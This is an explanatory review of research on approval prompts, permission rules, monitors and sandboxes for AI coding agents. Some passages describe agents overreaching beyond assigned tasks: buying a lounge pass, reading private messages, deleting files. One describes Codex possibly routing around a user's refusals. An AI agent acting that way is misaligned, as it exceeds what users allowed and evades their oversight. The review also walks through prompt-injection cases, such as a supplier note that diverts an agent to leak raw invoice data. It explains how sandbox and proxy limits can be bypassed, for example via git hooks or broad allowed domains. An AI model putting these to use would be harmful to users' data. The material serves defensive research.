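People can also approve a dangerous action because the prompt leaves out what they need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request is dangerous only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

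The researchers tested four approval interfaces on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each person used one interface and made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests were harmless and half broke a restriction the user had set. The tasks involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, with up to 12 steps before the request.

The first interface was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the call, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the decision. It quoted the user's restriction, showed the exact action, and stated the combined effect in a sentence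 or two: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and approving would send it to the auditor. Users could open the log entries that supported this statement. The ledger did not label the action a violation, so users still had to judge that themselves.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
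| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Participants who saw the conventional prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. They each made only 12 decisions and typically spent 16 seconds on one, so neither habituation nor haste is a convincing explanation. Most of them probably couldn't tell that the requests were unsafe. Approvals of unsafe requests were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the conventional prompt, which suggests that missing information was a large part of the problem.

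The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. The consequence statement reduced unsafe approvals by a further 8.3 points compared with the log. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. With 20 people per interface, the study was too small to show whether arranging the facts this way helps beyond providing them. People decided about five seconds faster with the statement than with the log, and they answered slightly more questions about the situation correctly. But when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface.

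Both detailed interfaces took more effort to use. On a standard workload questionnaire, participants scored the conventional prompt at 27, the log at 44 and the consequence statement at 43. They also refused more harmless requests when using the detailed interfaces. Consequence statements are practical only if the agent seldom asks for approval. At the median speed, judging 200 a day would take an hour and 51 minutes, more than three times the 33 minutes in the earlier example, while judging ten would take less than six minutes.

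Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which must have kept participants alert. A developer who sees one unsafe request in thousands would almost certainly approve a larger share of both safe and unsafe requests, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare. The four percentages for unsafe approvals are therefore useful for comparing the interfaces, but not for estimating how often developers would approve unsafe requests in practice.

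The participants also saw only correct consequence statements, which software would have to produce in a real product. The researchers built a monitor that records where the contents of each file came from and checks the agent's next action against the user's restrictions. In a separate test, it caught 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for the other six. Users would get no warning about a missed violation, and a confident but wrong statement might mislead them more than a bare prompt would.

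Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions without human approval. Without blocking, two small open models, released in 2024 and 2025, carried out an unsafe action in 110 of 240 runs that contained an attack. With blocking, they did so in 13, and the number of harmless tasks they finished fell from 214 to 206 out of 240. The test cases differed from those in the user study, so the 13 runs aren't directly comparable to the 24% of unsafe requests that people approved. When the record of the agent's actions had gaps, the monitor caught fewer violations and one agent completed only 77% of its harmless tasks.

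### Rules set in advance

A user could avoid repeated decisions by making them once, before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 on 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging an airport trip. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

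Yan compared three designs. In the first, 34 people approved or refused every action. In the second, a model handled eight actions automatically and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the 44 people in that group. In the third, 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

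People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, stopping 40% of it, compared with 60% in the group that approved every action and 54% in the group with the model. After adjustment, the rule-writers were 20.1 percentage points behind the group that approved every action, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1. Their 14.5-point difference from the group with the model was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan had added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment ended, but the original random sample gave a similar result.

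Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most decisions still came back to them as prompts. They approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group.

It isn't clear why the rule-writers approved so much, and Yan did not ask participants for their reasons. Those who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the remaining prompts went to people who were more open to such actions. That can't be the whole reason, because even counting the overreach that "never" rules blocked, 60% of all overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people asked to approve each action. Perhaps some felt they had already taken care of safety by writing rules.

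Some of the overreach was also fairly welcome. In the group that decided on every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would appreciate, but only 21% let the assistant post publicly that the user was away. People were still distinguishing between actions after a run of prompts, so they weren't just answering by reflex, at least in a session of about 11 minutes.

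The results don't support the idea that people will examine prompts more carefully if they see fewer of them. The first group answered all 18 prompts, yet it approved the smallest share of overreach. The rule-writers answered 10.9 prompts on average, and the group with the model answered 10. Habituation has little time to develop in a short session, so the advantage of fewer prompts might appear only over days or weeks.

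Rules didn't reliably save time either. Participants who approved everything spent 142 seconds on their 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each, close to the 10 seconds assumed in the earlier calculation. Those who wrote rules spent 129 seconds including the set-up, but the difference could be due to chance. The saving would probably grow on a longer job, because people write the rules only once.

Yan suggests that software could track a user's repeated answers and propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient. For actions that the user can undo, Yan proposes a short countdown after which the agent goes ahead unless the user cancels. Unlike with the forced delay, an inattentive user doesn't hold up the work. But an inattentive user also approves everything, which is tolerable only if the actions really are reversible. Yan has not tested either idea.

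### Do the results apply to developers?

None of these experiments was designed to study professional developers, and Yan deliberately excluded them. The findings on habituation are the most likely to apply to developers, because habituation is a basic process of perception and even students who had passed a quiz on exactly what to look for grew careless. Developers may also see far more than five prompts a day.

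Developers' skill should help when the prompt contains the information needed to judge the request. A developer can recognise a command that deletes a folder, whereas Android users often misunderstood what a permission meant. Skill helps much less with the kind of request Hossain and colleagues studied. A request to run `build.sh` looks routine, but whether it is safe depends on what the agent wrote into that script ten steps earlier. The developer would have to remember that edit or go back and find it, which takes much longer than ten seconds.

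Yan's result on rules is the hardest to apply to developers. Her participants had to choose one rule for all spending or all deletion before they had seen the agent do anything, and "ask" was a reasonable answer to such a broad question. In Claude Code, developers can write allow, ask and deny rules for particular commands, folders and web domains, and they can do so after seeing the same test command twenty times. They will probably choose "allow" much more often than Yan's participants did. The danger then is that they write rules that are too broad, such as one that allows every Python command.

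## How carefully do developers check what agents ask to do?

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approve 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Both figures are higher than the 89–91% approval rate that Microsoft recorded for Vista's home users. Anthropic argues that the 97% rate suggests many users are clicking by reflex, but it could also mean that nearly all the requests were fine.

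### What a 97% approval rate shows

Suppose 2 out of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A developer who studies every request and refuses only those two approves 99.8%, while one who accepts everything without looking approves 100%. Both rates are above 97%, and they are too close to show which developer was careful. A third developer could refuse 30 requests because the command was wrong or the step unnecessary, approving 97%, and still approve both dangerous ones.

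Dangerous requests are probably rare. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions that agents took through its programming interface. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A developer who refused only those actions would approve 99.2% of the total. The sample doesn't closely match the actions Claude Code asks developers to approve, because only about half of it was software work and it included actions that would never have needed approval. An irreversible action can also be what the user wanted. But the figure makes it plausible that a careful developer would approve almost everything.

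The rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret too. Anthropic did not say which months or how many users either figure covers. People may have become less careful, or the models may have started proposing more sensible actions. The mix of users may also have changed, since anyone who had switched to auto mode or turned prompts off was no longer included in the figure.

Users were much more critical of plans, which Claude Code can write out for approval before it starts work. They rejected 39% of plans, against 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that Claude Code can get users to push back, but not that they would have rejected more permission requests if they had read them, because a safe plan may still not be what the user had in mind. Users also see a plan once, in ordinary language, before any work depends on it, whereas a permission request comes in the middle of the work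 and shows a command.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

To measure how many dangerous requests people stop, researchers have to plant some. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research company for a coding study. The testers answered permission prompts while working in an environment made for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt was changed, so approving it did not run the dangerous command.

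Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also counted the cases where the tester and the reviewer disagreed, and the rest of the table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

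The testers would have added very little as a second check alongside auto mode. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. Those six were about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain the drop, but so could differences between the testers, since each saw only one dangerous command and the two percentages come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the command would appear, and people who rush get through more prompts, so the later group may have included more testers who were careless from the start.

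The decline, whatever its cause, explains only a small part of testers' failure to catch dangerous commands. They already missed about five out of six early on, before they had much time to tire. A tool that only kept developers as alert as they were at the start of a session would still let most of these commands through.

Members of the public in the experiments described earlier did better than Anthropic's testers. They refused 45% of unsafe requests with Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt, and 60% of overreaching actions when they judged every action in Yan's study. The most likely reason is that bad requests were common in both experiments, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one in a whole session and had no reason to expect it.

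### How far to trust the 13.6%

Developers at work might catch more than 13.6%, because the testers were not working on their own code. A developer with a real project has something to lose and knows the project well enough to notice a command that doesn't belong. Paid testers mainly want to finish the session. But developers might also catch less, because the testers knew someone was watching, which usually makes people more careful, and the planted commands were obviously dangerous.

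It also isn't clear how many of the participants were developers. Anthropic describes them as "paid professional testers" in its text, but as "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces.

Anthropic also had a product to promote. It published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default, and both a low score for people and a high score for the reviewer supported that decision. It did not publish the list of commands, or say how many harmless requests the testers refused. The reviewer's 89% depends heavily on which commands were chosen, since auto mode blocked few harmful commands on a harder independent test in *Shall We Approve?* (2026). The choice should matter less for the testers' 13.6%, because subtler commands would presumably have fooled even more people. With this many testers, chance could move that figure by only about two percentage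 points either way.

Willison, who has no stake in auto mode, accepted that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't keep them safe. He was less convinced by Anthropic's claims about prompt injection and wanted more independent confirmation. His conclusion was to put more effort into running agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm, which is an argument for sandboxing.

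Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded each session on the harm done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for flagged sessions in auto mode was 2.4%.

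These were people's own projects, so the main objection to the experiment doesn't apply here. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work from the rest. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the harmful actions users saw in a prompt and how many an allow-rule let through without one. The comparison is weak evidence about how carefully people read prompts, but it does show that serious damage happens in sessions with approval prompts on.

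### What developers say about their own habits

Two independent research groups asked developers about this in the summer of 2026. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, most of them in the United States. Half used agents every day, and 79% used Claude Code. The researchers had discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions they received, because many were incomplete, duplicated or finished implausibly fast. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, most often from Sweden, and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

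In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could pick more than one answer, and many described something between careful reading and default approval. For instance, 31.8% said they check which file the request names, and 25.2% said they look mainly at the command or the title.

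About three-quarters of the developers said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Almost everyone was comfortable with read-only access, but 61.7% would never let an agent have sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights.

About a third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, since people were reporting on themselves. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then stopped caring because the requests were so similar. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. A third interviewee said that with a deadline three hours away, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

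Wu and colleagues asked how often people approved seven kinds of action without close review. Although 64% said they often did so for at least one kind, the share for any single kind was lower, ranging from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. For each kind, then, most respondents did not report often skipping close review. But even the 21% is a concern, because undoing an agent's changes can't make a leaked secret private again.

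Wu and colleagues also point out that quickly approving a familiar, low-risk action can be reasonable, so they treat it as a habit, not a mistake. They didn't ask about allow-rules, which developers can use to stop routine prompts. A developer who has done this sees only the unusual requests, so "often" could mean something quite different for them than for someone who sees every request.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

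Wu and colleagues found little sign that developers who carefully review an agent's code are also more careful about approving its actions. Among the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other 97. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Developers can come back to code after it is written, compare it with the old version and run tests on it. A permission request comes in the middle of the work, and the developer has to predict what a command will do before it runs. If the command reads a password file and sends it somewhere, the finished code will contain no trace of it, so reviewing the code carefully can't make up for approving the command carelessly.

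Developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact lines an agent has changed, less often approved four of the riskier kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Cautious developers may also be more likely to inspect diffs in the first place.

Developers who gave their agents more autonomy often approved more requests without close review. The researchers found this association in 48 of the 77 combinations of development work and action type they tested. More autonomy was not associated with using more safeguards in any of the 110 combinations they tested. Developers who delegate the most may therefore pay the least attention to approval prompts.

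Respondents who knew about the dangers reported less care. Nearly three-quarters of all respondents knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents, and 70% of them often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts, but the association remained. Developers of systems whose failure could injure people or stop operations also reported less care than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action.

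The survey suggests that warnings alone are unlikely to fix the problem. This fits the experiment by Vance and colleagues, in which people stopped refusing risky apps although they remained worried about them. But one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees did become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. The survey doesn't establish that learning about incidents makes people careless, because it took place at one point in time and the influence could run the other way. Developers who approve requests without looking may have had more go wrong. The comparison group was also small, at 46 people.

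### Where the surveys and the experiment disagree

In a survey, 47.7% of developers said they read requests carefully, and in a separate question 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. If even the lower figure is accurate, and careful readers recognise a clearly dangerous command, at least 47.7% of such commands should be stopped, but Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6%.

Part of the gap comes from comparing different people in different situations. Salerno and colleagues' respondents were volunteers interested enough in the subject to answer questions about it, and they were describing their own work, where mistakes have consequences. Developers may also read a request carefully to see whether it will fix the bug rather than to check whether it is dangerous.

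But people tend to overestimate how careful they are, and the two answers from the same 107 respondents suggest some of this. At least 22% said that they pay close attention but did not say that they read requests carefully. Both can be true, since a person can decide at a glance which requests to read, but that only works if they can spot the dangerous ones at a glance. Testers who intended to look harder at anything destructive had a very clear cue to do so, and most of them still approved the command.

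People's statements about what they would never allow are also an unreliable guide to what they will approve. Yan asked participants beforehand how an assistant should handle particular actions. When later prompted to approve actions they had answered with "never", they did so in 24 of 56 cases, and 17 of the 35 people who wrote rules did this at least once. These participants were not developers and nothing real was at stake, but the 61.7% of practitioners who would "never" grant access to sensitive data were also answering in advance, so their answers may not predict what they would approve either. Yan's participants felt in control under all three designs, although the designs differed in how much overreach got through, so a developer's sense of control is poor evidence that approval prompts are working.

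Surveys and observation both suggest that developers check less carefully over time. A third of surveyed practitioners admit they have become less careful, and Anthropic's testers caught less after many prompts than after a few.

Requiring approval or a warning before risky actions was the most common safeguard among Wu and colleagues' respondents, at 63%. This safeguard only works if somebody reads the request, but 64% of the same sample often approved at least one kind of action without reading the request closely. Only 20% kept or checked a log of what their agents had done, so most would have no record to consult if they approved a bad request. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% wanted such a log.

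### Watching the agent instead

Experienced developers may stop approving each action and instead intervene when something goes wrong. This is Anthropic's interpretation of its study of agent autonomy, in which new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

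The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users grant agents more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". That seems fair, because although the interruption rate nearly doubled with experience, even experienced users let about 91% of turns run to the end. The data can't distinguish uninterrupted turns that users watched closely from those that ran while users were away.

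People interrupt agents mostly for reasons other than safety. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group, 32%, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% said it had changed more than they had asked for. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

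This helps to explain why people reject so many plans and so few permission requests. Developers mostly check whether the agent is doing the right job, and they can see that directly in a plan. Risky commands may also be rarer than misunderstandings. Either way, developers get much more practice at spotting an agent that is doing the wrong job than one that is about to do damage.

Developers who watch an agent may also be too slow to stop it. The agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files took 103 seconds. To intervene, a developer has to be looking at the right window and understand what is happening, and a single command can finish before anyone has read it. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 52.3% said they check the result once the agent has finished. That can catch a bad edit, which Git can usually reverse, but it's too late to stop a password from leaking.

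Refusing a request may not stop an agent from pursuing the same approach. One interviewee turned down several of Codex's requests while debugging. Codex then stopped asking and carried on, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. Agents are supposed to look for another route when a user blocks one, so this may not have been a malfunction. But the prompt only let the developer reject a single action, when they had meant to rule out an approach.

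### What happened when agents damaged files

Another way to study review is to look at what went wrong when agents caused damage. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users report faults in software. Of these 290 reports, 158 were confirmed incidents, 49 were demonstrated attacks and 83 were weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Claude Code and Codex accounted for just over half of the reports.

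Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports, a little over a third. A report could have several causes. The model was a cause in 168, for example because it misunderstood the task, and the software around the model was a cause in 218. The researchers labelled the first 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and checked its work.

In 80 of those 105 reports, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking. In 31, including six of those 80, a prompt appeared but gave the user too little information to judge the request. The researchers think users turn prompts off because there can be hundreds in one session, and that these users have accepted the risk to avoid the interruptions.

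The uninformative prompts are hard to judge even for a developer who reads them. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex requested approval for a short program that checked whether the file existed, changed it and searched it afterwards, and offered not to ask again about the editing command it had used. Other requests were brief but no clearer, such as `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever code that file contains. Anthropic's testers missed most commands that were obviously dangerous, and any danger in requests like these would be less obvious.

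Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the reports that made the timing clear. Still, the loss was at least partly permanent in 40% of the cases with a known outcome.

The collection can't show how often review fails or works. Developers who refuse a bad command have nothing to report, so the successes are missing, and people are more likely to write about a wiped drive than a damaged test file. Prompts also might not have prevented the 80 cases in which they were off. If developers are like Anthropic's testers, most would have approved the command.

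### Do developers relax when the agent is contained?

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. Developers most often wanted more reliable work (66% of the 175 usable answers), but 34% wanted firmer limits on what the agent could do, such as permissions and protection for sensitive data, and 19% wanted ways to contain or reverse mistakes, including sandboxes. One respondent wanted to set the agent's access exactly "without having to supervise every action". Respondents answered in their own words, so the researchers hadn't prompted them to mention limits. However, developers who want limits may not tolerate those that break commands.

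Salerno and colleagues found that 82.2% of practitioners were more willing to grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81.3% were more willing when the access had a clear boundary. Three of the interviewees said they also pay less attention to requests when the agent works in a controlled or isolated environment.

Skipping careful checks is sensible for actions that stay inside the sandbox. If an agent can reach only a disposable copy of a project, a bad command does little harm, so by Herley's reasoning there isn't much point in checking it closely. An escalation request is different because the sandbox doesn't protect against the action the developer is approving.

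The survey question didn't separate requests to act inside a sandbox from requests to leave one, and it measured what people said they would do. Developers might be just as relaxed about requests to leave. Anthropic's experiment can't show whether they are, because it compared early prompts with late ones, not the two kinds of request.

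## What does a sandbox block, and where does it get in the way?

How often developers have to judge an escalation request depends on how many ordinary commands the sandbox blocks. Most agent sandboxes reuse operating system features built for other purposes, and some of these features are poorly suited to development work.

### File limits

Suppose a sandboxed agent wants to run a project's tests.

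1. The coding tool turns the user's settings into a policy that lists the folders the command may read and the folders it may change.
2. The tool asks the operating system to start the command under that policy.
3. Any program that the command starts inherits the same limits.
4. Whenever one of these programs tries to open or change a file, the operating system checks the policy. If the policy doesn't permit it, the attempt fails, often with an error such as "Operation not permitted".
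5. The tool returns the command's output to the model, including any error.

A rule against particular commands couldn't replace a sandbox. The makers of Zed, a code editor with its own agent, explain that the same command can be written in too many ways for a rule to catch them all.

On a Mac, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Zed all use Seatbelt, a part of macOS that restricts a program to what a written profile allows. Haugland and two colleagues at Cursor write in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (2026) that Seatbelt dates from 2007 and has been deprecated since 2016. Important programs such as Chrome still depend on it.

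On Linux, Claude Code, Codex and Zed use bubblewrap, which gives a command its own view of the computer's files. Bubblewrap can make the whole disk read-only except the project folder. Codex adds seccomp, which blocks unsafe system calls (a system call is a program's request to the core of the operating system). Cursor combines seccomp with Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts which files a program can open. On Windows, these tools can run their Linux sandbox inside WSL2 (Windows Subsystem for Linux 2).

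By default, sandboxes limit writing much more than reading. In Claude Code's sandbox, a command can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, but it can read almost every file on the computer. Anthropic warns that this includes files that hold passwords and access tokens, unless the user lists them for protection. Cursor has a similar default, but its *Run Modes* describes a setting added in October 2026 that restricts reading to the project and approved folders. Default limits like these probably wouldn't have hidden the access token that the agent at PocketOS found.

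Sandboxes also protect some files inside the project. Git, for example, can run scripts called hooks whenever somebody makes a commit. If an agent could change a hook, the agent's code would run outside the sandbox the next time the developer committed. Claude Code therefore blocks changes to the hooks and to Git's configuration, but leaves the rest of the `.git` folder writable so an agent can commit its work. Codex blocks the whole folder, which is why the commit in the earlier example needed an escalation request. Zed also blocks the whole folder and doesn't let the agent ask for access to it. The agent can still ask to run a command without the sandbox, so a developer who wants it to commit may have to lift every limit for that command.

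### Network limits, and why a sandbox needs both

Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can't connect to the internet directly. They can reach only a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on network traffic. The proxy checks the site's name and allows the connection if that name is on the user's list of allowed sites, which starts empty.

Cursor by default allows access to nearly a hundred domains, including GitHub and the main sources of packages for Python, JavaScript and other languages. Codex turns network access off by default. A user who turns it on gives commands unrestricted access unless they also turn on a separate proxy feature and write rules for it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

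A proxy only works with programs that support one. The downloader `curl`, the package manager `npm` and Git over HTTPS do, but most database drivers and plain `ssh`, which developers use to log in to other machines, do not. In Claude Code's sandbox, these connections fail even when the user has allowed the site, and the error looks like an ordinary network fault.

Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file limits and network limits. Without network limits, an agent diverted by prompt injection could read the user's login keys and send them to an attacker. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox by changing files that other programs trust. Because commands can read so much by default, it is mainly the network limit that keeps secrets on the machine.

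But the proxy normally checks only where data is going, because the contents are encrypted. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data be stolen through it, since anyone can have an account there. Many developers need GitHub every day, so they can hardly block it.

Anthropic partly solves this with what it calls masking. Claude Code gives the command a meaningless placeholder instead of a real access token, and the proxy inserts the real one only in requests to sites the user has chosen, so the command never holds a secret it could leak. Masking takes some setup and needs an experimental feature that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. On a Mac, Claude Code can mask a token in an environment variable, but if the user sets a file to be masked, it blocks the file instead, and any tool that logs in with that file stops working in the sandbox.

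### What Cursor and OpenAI ruled out

Cursor considered three other designs for the Mac before it chose Seatbelt. Apple's App Sandbox, which is meant for programs in the Mac App Store, would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. Programs the agent had written or altered could then have inherited Cursor's trust. Containers, which package a program with the files it needs, would have limited agents to Linux programs. Virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer, took too long to start and used too much memory.

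On Linux, no existing project supported `.cursorignore`, a file where users list what the agent must not see. Cursor built its own sandbox, which finds the listed files and replaces them with copies that commands can't read or change. Haugland says finding these files is the slowest part of the Linux design.

Windows was harder. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or turn on Full Access. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, describes three Windows features that OpenAI rejected:

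- AppContainer suits an app that knows in advance what it will need, whereas a coding agent may run any tool on the machine.
- Windows Sandbox opens a separate, disposable desktop without the developer's own files and tools, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include it.
- Integrity labels would have let Codex write to the project by marking the folder as less trusted, but every other untrusted program could then have written there too.

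OpenAI's first prototype of a Windows sandbox for Codex didn't ask for administrator rights. It controlled file changes well, but programs could ignore the settings it used to limit network access, and Wiesen calls that limit only "advisory". The replacement runs commands under a separate Windows account and uses the Windows firewall to block that account's internet access. Setting it up requires administrator rights, which some employees don't have on their work computers. Developers who do have them must grant them through a User Account Control prompt, the feature that annoyed people in Vista.

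### Containers, virtual machines and cloud sandboxes

A sandbox around each command is the lightest option. A developer can also put the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine, or use one that a company runs in the cloud. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares how much work each option takes to set up for Claude Code.

| Type of sandbox | Startup | Setup | What the agent can still reach |
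|---|---|---|---|
| Around each command | Very quick | Minimal on a Mac, low on Linux | Most files, to read; the project, to change; allowed sites |
| Container | Slower, especially if it must first download its contents | Medium to high | Folders the user shares with it; any site its firewall allows |
| Virtual machine | Slow enough for Cursor to reject it | High | Whatever files and network access the user gives it |
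| Cloud session | Depends on how much the provider has prepared | None for Anthropic's, beyond a subscription and usually a GitHub account | The project's code and allowed sites, but not the developer's own computer |

Startup time matters most when the sandbox restarts for every command. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a lightweight sandbox for Linux, points out that an agent's command may last only 50 milliseconds, so the preparation a container needs can be out of proportion to the work. Its goal is to start in under 10 milliseconds. If an agent runs 200 commands and each waits one second for a new virtual machine, the waiting adds 3 minutes and 20 seconds. If the agent uses one virtual machine for the whole session, it waits only one second.

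Cloud sandboxes can be slow for a different reason. They often have to fetch packages, data or a whole saved environment from remote storage before any work begins (*Readie*, 2026). Readie keeps a set of prepared environments and copies the smallest one that contains most of what a program needs. OpenAI did something similar in September 2025, when it began keeping containers ready between Codex's cloud tasks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5 Codex Update*, OpenAI said this cut the median time to complete a task by 90%. Since this saves only preparation time, preparation must previously have taken up most of a typical task.

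Running in the cloud also changes which secrets the agent can reach. Codex prepares a cloud environment with network access and any secrets the user has supplied, then removes the secrets and by default disconnects the network before the agent starts. This is safer, but a developer has to list the project's packages beforehand, because the agent can't download a missing one later. Anthropic's cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub login outside the sandbox. A proxy adds the login to each request after checking, for example, that the agent is pushing only to the branch it was given.

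Stronger isolation doesn't protect anything the developer puts inside the sandbox. Anthropic notes that any sandbox with network access can leak whatever the agent can read. OpenAI similarly warns that if Codex runs with full access in a container, a malicious project could steal everything inside, including the Codex login.

Virtual machines can also be awkward to work in. *SideKernel* (2026) tested five Mac sandboxes based on microVMs, which are small virtual machines that start quickly. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19 of 23 tests of what a developer could do in them, and the other three passed 12. SideKernel is the paper's own product, and some of the others are designed mainly for uses other than everyday development, but even the best two failed four tests. Docker Sandboxes does solve one problem with Claude Code's built-in sandbox. The agent can use the `docker` command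 because each virtual machine has its own copy of Docker.

### A GitHub command that failed

A thread on Cursor's forum, *Cursor in agents window can't access github via gh*, describes a blocked command in unusual detail. The user, who had a version of Cursor from the end of May 2026, asked the agent to do routine work on GitHub, such as opening a pull request (a proposal to merge a change into a project). The agent used `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool.

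Cursor's default allowlist included `github.com`, so ordinary Git commands worked. But `gh` sends its requests to `api.github.com`, which wasn't on the list. The sandbox blocked the connection and returned the same error code that a website uses to refuse access. `gh` treated the error as coming from GitHub and reported that the user's login token was invalid.

The agent treated the error as accurate and asked the user to log in again. The user showed that `gh` worked in their own terminal. Cursor had added a note under each result explaining that the command had run in a sandbox and how the agent could request more access. But in this part of the app, the agent's tool didn't accept that request. The software dropped it without warning, so every retry ran in the same sandbox.

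The user never got an escalation request to approve. The user and the agent lost about 30 minutes to the wrong diagnosis, according to the report's estimate. Over the following week, the user passed about ten GitHub tasks to another agent session. Each handover took about five minutes, compared with about 30 seconds to run the command directly. The agent seems to have written much of the report, so these figures are probably rough. A Cursor employee then explained the cause, and the user fixed the problem by adding `api.github.com` to a settings file.

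In Claude Code, the same command should lead to a decision much sooner, because it waits inside the sandbox while Claude Code asks the user whether to allow the new address. If a command fails for another reason, the agent can ask to run it again outside the sandbox, and in Manual mode the user sees a prompt with "unsandboxed" in its title. On a Mac, `gh` can fail even after the user has allowed the address, because it may not be able to check GitHub's security certificate under Seatbelt. For this case, Anthropic suggests a setting that always runs `gh` outside the sandbox.

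The developer's choices leave very different amounts of protection:

| Decision | Result | Limits that remain on the command |
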